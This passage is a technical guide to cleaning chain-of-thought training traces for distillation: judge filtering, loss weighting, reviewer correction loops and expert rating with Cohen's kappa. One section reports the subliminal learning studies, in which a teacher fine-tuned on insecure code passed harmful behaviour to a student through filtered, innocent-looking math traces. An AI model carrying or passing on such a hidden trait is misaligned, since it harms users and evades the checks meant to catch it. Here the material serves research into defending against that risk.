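A second score, C, is the judge's average confidence over several attempts that the trace leads to the correct answer, with negative verdicts counted as zero. The final score is R = F × C. For example, a trace with five steps has four places to cut, so five error types give 20 comparisons. If the original wins 15 of them, F is 0.75, and if C is 0.8, R is 0.6.

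A sound continuation should clearly beat a damaged one, while a flawed continuation should win less often. But a trace with a small error can still beat one with a large error, so a high score does not prove that every step is right, nor does a low score prove an error. One trace about a power of 1 scored only 0.596 and included the irrelevant but harmless remark that any number raised to the power of 0 is 1.

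None of the five error types changes how certain a claim sounds or leaves out part of the task. A builder could add both kinds of error, for instance by changing "suggests" to "proves" or deleting the limitation from the sales answer. Varying the order of the two continuations would also help, because the published prompt puts the original first, which would inflate every score if the judge tends to choose the first option.

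Sun and colleagues tested whether the scores help choose among several traces for the same question. With the full method, GPT-4o-mini reached 86.6% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 78.7% for a single trace and 82.8% for a majority vote. These gains are hard to interpret because the published prompt for the second score includes the correct answer. If the researchers used that prompt as published, the method used information that the alternatives lacked. A builder with gold answers would have that information too, but could get part of the benefit from a simple answer filter.

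The selected traces also helped as examples in a prompt, with five of them raising GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 49.6% to 63.4%. Sun and colleagues did not fine-tune a student on the selected traces, so the method's value for training is still unknown.

The standard version needs about three model calls per step even with one error type, so a 30-step trace takes 91 calls. A lighter version checks only three random places and needs seven calls, which is practical for a large set, but it can miss an error in a long trace.

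### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 traces, 200 of them flawed. A judge catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. It discards 160 flawed traces and 80 sound ones, so a third of the 240 discarded traces were sound. Of the 760 that remain, 40 (5.3%) are flawed.

This assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch every flawed trace. Suppose instead that half of the flawed traces contain an error the teacher makes regularly and the judge makes too. The judge treats these 100 traces as sound, so it rejects 10 and keeps 90. It still catches 80 of the other 100 and misses 20. The training set then has 110 flawed traces out of 830, or 13.3%.

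After filtering, the shared error also accounts for 82% of the flawed traces, up from half. Students are more likely to learn regular errors than scattered ones, so a filter like this keeps most of the more harmful errors while removing many of the less harmful ones.

Requiring five positive votes, as Lee and Liang do at each stage, does not solve this problem. The table is calculated on the assumption that each vote is independent and has the error rates above.

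| Filter | Traces kept | Flawed traces kept | Sound traces discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no shared error | 760 | 40 (5.3%) | 80 |
| One vote, shared error | 830 | 110 (13.3%) | 80 |
| Five votes, no shared error | 472 | 0 | 328 |
| Five votes, shared error | 531 | 59 (11.1%) | 328 |

Extra votes remove nearly all the errors that the judge can recognize, but also discard 41% of the sound traces. They barely reduce the share of errors that the judge cannot recognize. Votes from the same model on the same trace are not independent, so five votes will remove fewer traces of both kinds than the table shows.

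A judge from another model family may miss different errors, though Sun and colleagues warn that different models can share biases. Running code or checking a calculation with a program is safer where possible. Inserting known errors into sound traces helps estimate how many errors the judge catches, but the estimate can be too high because a model is unlikely to insert an error that it does not recognize as one.

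The waste increases as the data gets cleaner. With only 20 flawed traces in 1,000, the same judge would discard 16 of them and 98 sound ones. The share of flawed traces would fall from 2% to 0.5%, but 86% of the discarded traces would be sound. For such a set, it makes more sense to use the judge's verdicts to choose which traces a person rechecks.

### Weights from the student's loss

Instead of discarding a doubtful trace, a builder can reduce its influence on training. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, base the weight on the student's loss for the reasoning, Lᵣ, and its loss for the answer, Lₐ. Their method is called CoPeD. The weight of trace *i* is

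wᵢ = softmaxᵢ(−(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ)

The softmax turns the values into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger τ makes the weights more equal. Xie and colleagues say the first two terms measure the trace's overall quality and the third measures how well reasoning and answer fit together. But the three terms always add up to twice the larger loss, so the weight depends only on whichever of the two, reasoning or answer, is less likely under the student model.

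For example, take three traces and set τ to 5:

| Trace | Lᵣ | Lₐ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts are likely | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| The answer is unexpected after the reasoning | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| The reasoning is unfamiliar | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

This method should catch the second trace, because its reasoning does not seem to support its answer. The third could be wrong, or it could contain a correct method that the student has not learned yet. To reduce that problem, Xie and colleagues start with equal weights and switch to the method's weights only after the student has had some training. A familiar error still gets a high weight, so CoPeD does not protect against errors that the student already tends to make.

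With GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher and LLaMA2-7B as the student, the training weights alone raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, from 58.5% to 60.9%. Average accuracy over that test and four others rose from 44.3% to 49.4%. With Mistral-7B as the student, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 72.5% to 74.1%.

### Masking errors that the teacher corrected

In some traces, such as the earlier one about 120 apples, the teacher makes an error and then corrects it. Jang and colleagues keep the whole trace in the student's context but calculate the loss only from the start of the last recheck, or from the beginning if the trace has none. The student can still use the wrong result as context for the correction but is not directly trained to write it.

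Claude 3.5 Sonnet located the last recheck in each trace and put "Wait!" in front of it. The training set had 12,000 traces with a recheck and 8,000 without. Qwen2.5-7B trained with masking scored 83.1% on GSM8K (78.2% without masking), 71.3% on MATH (67.8%) and 58.7% on AMC 2023 (52.3%). Llama-3.1-8B gained about five points on each test.

The mask covers everything before the last recheck, including sound steps, so it wastes much of the teacher's work. This makes the 8,000 traces without a recheck important, because the student learns from them how to start and complete a solution. Errors the teacher never noticed also stay in the loss if they come after the masked section or in a trace without a mask. A more precise version would mask only the wrong step, but a judge would have to find it first.

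### Weights for each token

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, adjust the weight at every token. Their method requires the teacher's token probabilities, so it does not work with a finished set of traces alone. At each position, the teacher and the student both propose a next token. A process reward model, trained to score individual reasoning steps, rates the two proposals from 0 to 1, and the weight is

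w = r(student's token) / (r(teacher's token) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the student's token scores 0.4 and the teacher's 0.8, training moves the student toward the teacher with half the usual strength.

The weight can make the student learn more from an invalid step, although its name suggests protection against such steps. If the teacher's token scores 0.2 and the student's 0.8, the weight is 4, and the student moves toward the teacher's probabilities four times as strongly. Saadi and Wang do this on purpose, because they take a high score for the student's token as a sign that the student can learn easily at that point. In a comparison of a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student's token scored at least as well as the teacher's at 28.8% of positions.

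The method did improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 59.96% on a set of mathematics tests, 2.09 points above the best alternative, and the older Qwen2-Math-1.5B scored 1.59 points above its best alternative. A builder can use the method to decide how much a student should learn at each point in a trace, but needs other ways to remove the teacher's errors.

### Traits that pass through a filter

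A filter that removed every visible error might still leave something harmful. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This model then wrote chains of thought for GSM8K problems. The researchers removed the traces with wrong answers, used another model to remove any that looked harmful or out of place, and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest.

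The student gave harmful answers to some open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics. Students trained on traces from ordinary teachers rarely did. The filtered traces had correct answers and no obvious sign of the trait, so none of the checks above would have given a reason to reject them.

The effect seems to require the teacher and student to share a base model. In a related experiment, a teacher prompted to love owls wrote only lists of numbers. A student with the same base model, trained on these lists, named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Such preferences generally did not pass between models with different bases. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under simplified conditions, one small training step on any text from the teacher moves a student with the same starting parameters toward the teacher, or at least not away from it.

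In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding these tokens from the loss mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts often did too. Finding the tokens requires a comparison teacher without the trait, and a builder who does not suspect a trait is unlikely to have one.

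In plain self-distillation, the teacher has no additional trait to pass on, because the student starts as the same model. The risk arises when the teacher and student share a base model but someone has fine-tuned the teacher further. A builder who doesn't know what that fine-tuning involved can choose a teacher with a different base, though its traces may be harder for the student to learn from. Otherwise, the builder has to test the trained student on questions unrelated to the training set.

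## Reviewing and correcting traces before training

Filtering out a flawed trace also removes its sound steps, and a hard problem may have no other trace. Alternatively, a reviewer, either a model or a person, can locate the error and propose a correction before the trace enters the training set. This keeps more of the data, but every rewrite can introduce a new error.

### One question through the loop

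T3LLM, the method in *Chain-of-thought Reviewing and Correction for Time Series Question Answering* (December 2025), is a useful example of the whole procedure. A worker model writes the traces, a reviewer model inspects them, and a student model learns from the reviewed traces. The questions are about time series, which are measurements in time order, so the reviewer can check most statements in a trace against the numbers in the question. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was both worker and reviewer, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was the student.

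Suppose a shop's sales over eight weeks were 40, 42, 39, 41, 62, 40, 42 and 41. The true-or-false question is whether sales have stayed at a higher level since week 5, and the gold answer is "false".

1. The worker writes four steps. The first four weeks average 40.5. The last four average 46.25. The average rose by almost six units, so sales have moved to a higher level. That level has now lasted four weeks. The worker answers "true".
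2. The reviewer, which also has the gold answer, goes through the steps in order. The two averages are correct. The third step is the earliest error, because a single week caused the whole rise.
3. The reviewer deletes the fourth step and the answer, and adds a comment: an average can rise because of one value, so the later weeks need a separate look.
4. The worker, which never sees the gold answer, continues from the comment. Weeks 6 to 8 average 41, about the same as before, and only week 5 stands out. It now answers "false".
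5. The reviewer finds no further error and returns a marker meaning that the trace needs no change.

The loop runs for at most three rounds, and then the version with the right answer goes into the training set. For a forecast, the version whose numbers are closest to the reference goes in, even if those numbers are wrong. The reviewer also looks for wrong steps in traces whose final answer is right, so the loop can repair flawed traces that a filter checking only final answers would keep.

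The paper is inconsistent about the third step of the review. In the main text, the reviewer removes the wrong reasoning step, but under the published prompt it copies that step and puts the comment after it. Because the training loss covers the whole trace, keeping the wrong step teaches the student to write a bad inference and then criticize it, while removing it teaches the student to criticize something that isn't there. A builder could keep the wrong step in the text but leave it out of the loss, as Jang and colleagues did with errors that the teacher itself had identified.

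The published prompts are also wasteful. If the first error is in step 8 of 10, the reviewer writes out all eight steps before its comment, and the worker then writes them out again before adding new ones. That makes at least 18 steps of output, compared with 10 for a fresh attempt. A program can cut the trace and join the pieces with almost no compute, and it won't miscopy a number.

### How much of the gain comes from correction

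The two datasets contain about 124,000 training questions. The table gives accuracy in percent on one of them, TMQA. The baseline is the student model with the same reasoning prompt as the worker.

| Version | True or false | Multiple choice | Classification | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| T3LLM | 76.6 | 63.5 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| T3LLM, DeepSeek-V3 as reviewer | 68.0 | 60.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
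| T3LLM, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as reviewer | 64.8 | 58.9 | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| T3LLM, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as worker | 61.8 | 57.3 | 49.6 | 52.0 |

The 13-point gain on true-or-false questions is far too large to be chance with 2,131 test questions, but it mixes the effect of correction with that of training. The paper describes the baseline as prompting only, while T3LLM's student trained on traces from a much stronger model. Those traces might have helped the student even without review.

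The rows with other reviewers are more informative, because the worker, the student and the training stay the same. Replacing the strong reviewer with a weak one lowered the student's score on true-or-false questions by 11.8 points, from 76.6 to 64.8, which is barely above the baseline. That student should have done better if DeepSeek-R1's traces were enough by themselves, so good reviewing seems to add something. But a weak reviewer may also spoil sound traces, in which case a student trained on the worker's first drafts would have scored between 64.8 and 76.6, or even higher. Training such a student is the only way to find out.

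A strong reviewer could not make up for a weak worker. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was the worker, the student trained on reviewed traces that a copy of its own model had written, and it did no better than the baseline. The reviewer only comments, so the worker still has to find the right continuation.

The researchers also varied the maximum number of rounds. One round beat the baseline on every task, and results kept improving up to three rounds. They were stable up to five and slightly worse at ten. The researchers suggest that too many comments in a trace make the model answer more conservatively, but they did not test this separately. Three rounds is a reasonable limit for a builder, especially since each round adds two long model calls.

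### Checking and refining the teacher's text

The simplest change to this loop is to replace a failed trace completely. *VAA-CSEC* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with traces for correcting errors of meaning in Chinese sentences. The teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, receives a faulty sentence and its reference correction and explains how to get from one to the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 checks the explanation, and if it fails, the teacher tries again, up to three times. This produced traces for 11,204 of 11,338 sentence pairs in one dataset and 5,406 of 5,818 in the other.

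Regenerating a trace is easier than repairing it because nobody has to find the error. But this teacher is given the answer from the start, so even the approved traces are conditioned on it. When the student gave only its single most likely output, it did worse after training on traces than after training on the corrections alone. Training on traces did better only when the researchers took a majority vote over many outputs. Their finished system scored 47.7% on the first dataset, ahead of the other language-model methods, on a measure that favors precision over recall. That system also used reinforcement learning and voting, so its score is weak evidence of how well the checking works.

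*Audited Reasoning Refinement* (2025) starts with reasoning from the model to be trained, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A guide model evaluates this reasoning step by step and refines it. The original model then trains on the refined text and on pairs of better and worse versions. The test task involved diagrams of database designs. The comparison models include the untrained original, GPT-4o and versions with parts of the training removed. None of them trained on the unrefined reasoning, so any gain over them could come from the extra training rather than the refinement.

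Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Evo*, combine the work of several teachers. They start with traces from three reasoning models and from one further model under three different prompts. Some teachers also receive background knowledge that GPT-5-mini has worked out from the gold answer. When a trace ends in a wrong answer, a model keeps its reasonable opening, takes useful facts and steps from another trace and writes a new ending. Other rewrites add detail, delete redundant parts or use the gold answer to diagnose a mistake. A question can have up to 21 traces after five rounds, and the one with the highest score goes into the training set:

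Score = answer + 0.3 × length + 0.1 × knowledge

The answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Length scores 1 if normal, 0.5 if too long and 0 if too short. A judge rates the use of knowledge from 1 to 5. With these weights, the worst trace with a right answer totals 1.1 and the best trace with a wrong answer totals 0.8, so a trace with a right answer always scores higher than one with a wrong answer, however poor its reasoning.

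Feng and colleagues used 20,000 questions about biological protocols and 14,000 about chemistry. Compared with the best correct trace from any of the teachers, their method improved average results by 8.4% on the biology tests and 19.3% on the chemistry tests (relative gains). It also beat taking the best of 21 traces from a single teacher, so extra sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. With their method, Qwen3-8B put the steps of a protocol in exactly the right order 54.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% and 36.9% for those two alternatives.

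Extra data might explain some of the benefit. The method produced a usable trace for 72.9% of the biology questions, while choosing among the teachers' traces did so for 53.6%. If those rates apply to all 20,000 questions, the method's student had about 14,600 examples and the other student about 10,700. No teacher had solved the additional questions at first, so they were probably harder. If the benefit comes mostly from having more traces rather than better ones, a cheaper way to get usable traces for the unsolved questions might work as well.

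### Starting from the student's mistakes

In other designs, the student helps rewrite the traces. *Enhancing Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation through Error-Aware Self-Reflection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, in which the student first attempts each problem several times. It then receives DeepSeek-R1's trace and one of its own wrong attempts, analyses the mistake and rewrites the trace. A filter keeps the rewrites with correct answers. The researchers started from 10,000 mathematics problems and compared three kinds of training text. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four tests, with ten sampled answers per problem.

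| Student | DeepSeek-R1's original traces | Rewritten without the student's errors | Rewritten with the errors in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.5 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 27.3 | 28.1 |

This is close to a fair test because every student in a row trained on text about the same problems. Roughly half of the gain remains when the student rewrites the trace without seeing its errors. Part of that may be due to length, because Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from about 2,600 tokens to 1,500 after training on the rewrites. The number of examples may also differ, because a problem could supply a rewritten trace for each wrong attempt but only one original.

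Adding the student's errors to training without rewriting the traces was less useful. Compared with training on the original traces, it improved only the Llama student and made both Qwen students slightly worse, although Wu and colleagues describe it as an improvement.

REDIST, Li and colleagues' method for questions with supporting documents, edits the student's own attempts. A larger model revises attempts with right answers without receiving the gold answer separately, and uses the gold answer to repair the wrong ones. An untrained copy of the student then tries to answer the question with the help of each version. A version passes if the copy answers correctly, and the method selects the one that makes the gold answer most likely. Because the copy also has the documents, a version with a bad step could still pass.

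The repair step had little effect on MuSiQue, the test that matched the training data. Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% with repairs and 57.7% when failed attempts were left unrepaired. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was new to the student, the scores were 68.6% and 62.6%. Writing new explanations without the student's draft gave only 48.3% on that test, below the 57.7% from choosing the best unedited drafts. A correction that stays close to the student's own reasoning may therefore be more useful than a cleaner one written from scratch.

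Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, choose the correction based on how the student model fails. The student tries each problem five times. A program then calculates the share of attempts that are wrong and the share of those wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer.

- If at least three attempts are wrong and at least 80% of them agree, the error is stubborn. The teacher attacks the misconception from several angles.
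- If at least three are wrong but they agree less than that, the student has no stable method. The teacher supplies a complete, structured solution.
- If only one or two are wrong, the error is sporadic. The teacher keeps the sound opening and changes as little as possible.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes five corrections for each problem. A program keeps those with the right answer and picks the one whose first eight sentences after the point of error are most likely under the student model. In 90% of the training examples, the student's failed attempt is in the prompt, which is excluded from the loss, so the student can learn to respond to the error without learning to write it.

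Zhu and colleagues also ran the comparison that most other studies lack. They trained students on the same problems, with one trace per problem, and kept the teacher and training settings the same. They used 62,740 problems for Llama-3.1-8B and 65,760 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five tests.

| Training traces | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
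| Ordinary solutions by the teacher | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| A random correction with the right answer | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| The correction the student finds most likely | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| The same choice, but one correction prompt for every kind of failure | 72.9 | – |

Correction by itself added less than a point. Choosing corrections that suited the student added another 2.4 points for one student and 1.0 for the other. These results come from single runs, and repeated runs of the full method typically varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the smallest gains may be noise. In the last row, a single prompt that asked for minimal changes everywhere gave worse results than using the teacher's ordinary solutions uncorrected.

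### Errors that correction adds

A reviewer with the gold answer can reveal it without stating it. In the sales example, a comment that rejects the argument for "true" leaves only "false". T3LLM's ban on hints can't prevent this in a true-or-false question. The worker's new steps may then only justify an answer it has inferred, and traces like that did serious harm in the answer-conditioned experiments. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes similar contamination when a teacher writes medical reasoning with the diagnosis in view. Repeated attempts make a correct answer even weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a worker that guesses at random between two options will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.

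A builder can test for such leaks by giving another model the question and the reviewer's comment but not the data. If that model chooses the right answer more often than it does without the comment, the comment leaks the answer. Some leakage may be unavoidable when a question has only two options, and regenerating the trace from the question alone is safer in those cases.

Seeing the answer does not necessarily help a reviewer find the error either. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave Qwen3 models of three sizes the start of a student's solution and asked whether it was correct so far. Even with a full worked solution, the models recognized only 13.0 to 25.5% of the faulty openings, and the two larger models did worse than without the solution. Yet the solution helped all three continue correctly from a known error, raising their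 success rate by 22.5 to 26 points. Evidently, they could use the solution to solve the problem again without noticing what had gone wrong.

These models have at most eight billion parameters, so a reviewer like DeepSeek-R1 is probably better. Still, a builder should first test any reviewer on traces with known errors. It also makes sense to withhold the gold answer at first and reveal it only if the reviewer finds no error in a trace that must contain one.

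If a reviewer cuts a trace too late, the error stays in the part kept as sound, and the new steps may build on it. When Zhu and colleagues checked 50 of their traces, the teacher had located the first error accurately in 88%. They then deliberately moved the cut in 12% of the problems where a sound opening had been kept, and average accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%, so occasional misplaced cuts seem tolerable. Models often correct themselves inconsistently without reliable outside feedback, so *CausalOPD* (2026) aims to avoid misplaced cuts by cutting at the first step that breaks an explicit rule of the subject. This method works only in subjects whose rules can be written down.

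The T3LLM researchers attribute the slight fall at ten rounds to excessive comments, which can make a student model too cautious. A student trained on traces that all contain criticism may also criticize sound steps. Unless the aim is to teach self-correction, the builder can use the comments to write new steps, then delete both the comments and the wrong step. The remaining text needs another check because a later step may still refer to what was deleted.

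Polishing causes a different kind of damage. A model that deletes "unproductive" passages may delete the doubts that let a student model recover from its mistakes, and rewording can change a condition or a quantity. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting can introduce errors because they can't fully control it. Their filter catches only the errors that change the final answer.

Even sound corrections may not teach a student model to correct itself. Qiu and Agarwal took wrong attempts by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5.6-Sol mark an error in each and write an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the original model, given the instruction and the worked solution, then continued from the error. The researchers kept only continuations that reached the right answer and made sense on their own, and used them to replace a quarter, half or all of the students' standard training.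 Students trained on a larger share of corrections were better at predicting such corrections for new questions. But when students trained on corrections had to continue from an error themselves, they did worse than students that had only the standard training.

Training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. The pilot was small, with 125 questions for one model and 102 for the other, and the models already solved most of the held-out questions, so the failure to recover is less certain than the drop in competition accuracy. A further test with the smaller model linked that drop to the corrections themselves.

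One response is to choose corrections to which the student already assigns fairly high probability, and Zhu and colleagues' results support this. *TraceForge* (2026) goes further and writes new traces in the style of the student's model family while keeping the teacher's answer fixed. Its critic learns to distinguish genuine traces of that family from imitations without labels for correct steps, so a builder who uses such a critic still needs a separate check for errors.

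### Keep, repair, regenerate or drop

A builder can decide what to do with each trace in the following order, which starts with the smallest change.

1. Check the gold answer if several independent traces agree on a different one. T3LLM's reviewer treats any step that supports a contrary conclusion as wrong, so a mistaken gold answer would lead it to ruin a sound trace.
2. Keep the trace exactly as it is if the answer, the steps and the requirements all pass. A right answer is not enough, because the distilled medical model in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* often reached one through wrong steps.
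3. Repair the trace in place if the fault is local, such as a slip that no later step uses, a "proves" that should be "suggests", or a missing limitation.
4. Cut the trace and continue it if later steps depend on the error, the reviewer can explain which step went wrong first, and enough sound work comes before it to be worth saving. The model that continues should see the comment but not the gold answer.
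5. Regenerate the trace from the question alone if the teacher misread the question, the error is near the start, or two reviewers disagree about where it is. Three attempts is a sensible limit.
6. Drop the trace if no attempt passes. The builder should count the dropped problems by difficulty, since the hardest ones are likely to disappear first.

In the opening example about three months of sales, the trace without a limitation needs one more sentence stating it. The trace that switches to profit goes wrong in its second sentence, so regenerating it takes less work than keeping its opening. The trace with the claim of proof that demand is falling also needs replacing, because the overconfidence has changed its conclusion and softening the verb would not correct it.

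Every changed trace has to go through the original checks again, including the comparison with its source to catch changes in meaning. If the reviewer is only moderately reliable, a person should check a sample of its changes to traces that already had correct answers, because bad changes can do the most damage there.

The builder should repair only some of the traces that fail review. Repair is worth the effort in much the same cases as filtering, but it also helps when a subject has few sound traces, because the flawed ones can be corrected and kept.

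### The same traces without the correction

Every correction pipeline needs a control, which is a student trained the same way on uncorrected traces. The control set should cover the same questions as the corrected set, with the same number of traces for each, and keep the original wrong traces where the corrected set has repaired ones. The starting model, prompt format and number of training steps must also match. If the builder discards the wrong traces from the control, the comparison measures the benefit of having more questions as well as the benefit of correction.

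Qiu and Agarwal's main experiment shows how, without a control, an improvement can be credited to the wrong cause. Their students learned from a teacher that had the worked solution and used its thinking mode, while the students answered with that mode off. The 4B and 8B students improved, but most of the improvement came from the teacher's thinking mode rather than the solution. Students whose teacher had only the question ended up 15.2 points higher at 4B and 8.6 points higher at 8B.

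A second control should account for the computation that correction uses. Three rounds of review and continuation can add six model calls to the first attempt, and the builder could use the same computation to generate fresh traces and keep the best ones. Feng and colleagues' comparison with 21 traces from one teacher controls for the number of traces, but not for the computation used to judge and rewrite them. If fresh traces produce an equally good student, they are the better choice because they carry no risk of leaked answers or altered meaning.

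The effect of correcting traces may be hard to see if the reviewer changed only a small part of the set. If the reviewer repaired 1,000 of 10,000 traces, the corrected and uncorrected sets are 90% identical. The builder can make any difference clearer by training one student on only the 1,000 repaired traces and another on only the 1,000 originals. If the first student is no better in its answers or its reasoning, the builder can leave the originals as they are.

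## Rating by experts: rubrics, agreement and sample size

An automatic check needs something to compare a trace with, such as a gold answer, a calculation or a list of requirements. Many claims in medicine and law have no such reference. For example, a legal trace might quote a real judgment accurately without mentioning that a higher court has since overruled it, which a lawyer in that field would probably notice. Experts can also judge whether the evidence in a case justifies "probably" or "certainly", and whether a trace skips a step that any practitioner would take.

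*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) gives an example of a skipped step. DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the next step for a patient whose leg had suddenly lost its blood supply. It recognized the emergency and chose surgery, but the patient first needed heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. This question had a gold answer, so a filter would have caught the error. In a free-text treatment plan, only someone who knows the procedure would notice the missing step.

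Expert judgment is expensive, so most builders can afford to have experts rate only a sample of their traces. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, considered human annotation of safety reasoning too expensive and had a model grade their traces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAD-R1*, paid five master's students with medical backgrounds to review traces for 130,146 questions about medical images. Those traces average only 68 tokens, but at a minute each, a single pass would still take about 2,170 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks per student. For 10,000 long traces, two raters who each spend ten minutes on a trace would need about 3,300 hours between them.

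### A rubric with four scores

A rubric gives every rater the same questions and describes what each score means. The one below covers the main kinds of error in a trace, and raters use 2 and 4 for cases that fall between the described scores.

| Score for | 1 (low) | 3 (middle) | 5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual soundness | A false or invented claim supports the conclusion | The conclusion holds, but a side claim is false or has no support | Every claim is true or follows from the evidence |
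| Warranted certainty | The trace treats an open question as settled, or doubts everything | The main conclusion has the right strength, but a minor claim is too strong or too weak | The wording of every claim matches its evidence |
| Staying with the question | The trace answers a different question | The trace wanders or changes a term, then returns | Every step serves the question as asked |
| Meeting every instruction | The response misses the main request | It meets the main request but omits a smaller one | It meets every requirement |

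Raters should judge a claim's factual soundness as if it were worded with the right degree of certainty, so that a wrong degree of certainty lowers only the certainty score. For example, the sales trace in which a drop from 42 to 39 "proves that demand is falling" gets 5 for facts, 1 for certainty, 5 for staying with the question and 5 for instructions. These scores average 4 despite the 1 for certainty, so the builder should set a minimum for each score instead of averaging them. Raters also need a "cannot judge" option, since a cardiologist may not know whether a claim about skin disease is true.

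Specific questions tend to produce more agreement than general ones. When doctors rated reasoning for *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), they agreed most on relevance (0.919) and least on overall preference (0.710). Fine distinctions are also hard to reproduce. In *ER-Reason* (2025), two emergency physicians gave the same score only 52.6% of the time, but their scores for the final diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.766, so they mostly agreed on which diagnoses were more likely. A builder who only needs to keep or reject traces can therefore reduce each scale to pass or fail.

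It helps to try the rubric on a few traces before rating begins. For *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), the researchers read 30 wrong traces to define six types of error, and then two of the researchers sorted a set of 601 traces into these types. Raters can also label how serious each error is. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels "neutral", "minor", "major" and "fatal", but does not test whether its model judges apply them correctly.

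### Single steps and whole traces

Rating each step shows where a trace goes wrong, which a reviewer needs to know to repair it. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of medical traces with deliberate errors. In one, step 5 includes a made-up result for AFP, a tumor marker, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, yet the trace reaches the right diagnosis. Raters need a rule for whether steps 8 and 9 count as wrong. The simplest solution is to mark the earliest error and list the steps that depend on it.

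Step ratings are worse at catching omissions. Even after training on these errors, Zheng and colleagues' automatic step judge failed to detect nearly half of the missing prerequisites and about a third of the missing safety checks. Raters should therefore score the whole trace first, then mark the earliest error in any low-scoring trace. They should also compare the trace with the final answer. In one of Moëll and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek-R1's trace ended with the right option, but its answer gave a different one.

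### Blinding and disagreements

Raters should not know which model wrote a trace, whether anyone has corrected it or how the other rater scored it. The builder can shuffle original and corrected traces together and remove any labels. Withholding the gold answer until raters have given their first scores also helps, because a weak argument looks stronger to someone who knows that its conclusion is right. Even with these steps, a rater may still recognize a model's style.

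If two raters disagree, a third expert can decide. Zhang and colleagues had a senior imaging expert settle every disagreement in a sample of 1,000 traces. The builder should keep the raters' original scores, because scores revised after discussion make the raters look more consistent than they were.

Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it. They dropped 1,600 of 14,982 candidate examples because the correction failed this vote. Some of those corrections were probably mistakes, but the rule also removes cases where a physician noticed something the models could not, which are the main reason to hire a physician.

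### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who call nearly every trace sound will agree most of the time even if they guess. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters label 100 traces:

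| | Rater B: flawed | Rater B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: flawed | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Rater A: sound | 6 | 82 | 88 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 8 + 82 = 90 of the 100 traces, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. By chance they would both say "flawed" for 0.12 × 0.14 = 1.7% of traces and both say "sound" for 0.88 × 0.86 = 75.7%, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.774. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.56.

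Two raters who agree on 90% of traces can have very different kappa values. If each rater called half the traces flawed, kappa would be 0.80. If each flagged five of 100 traces and they never flagged the same one, kappa would be −0.05. A builder should therefore report the full table of ratings along with kappa. For scores from 1 to 5, a weighted kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

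In Zheng and colleagues' study, physicians independently labelled 5,763 steps from 1,000 examples. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators judged 1,000 traces on five yes-or-no criteria, including whether the image supports the reasoning and whether the trace contains invented findings. They agreed on 93.6% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.82.

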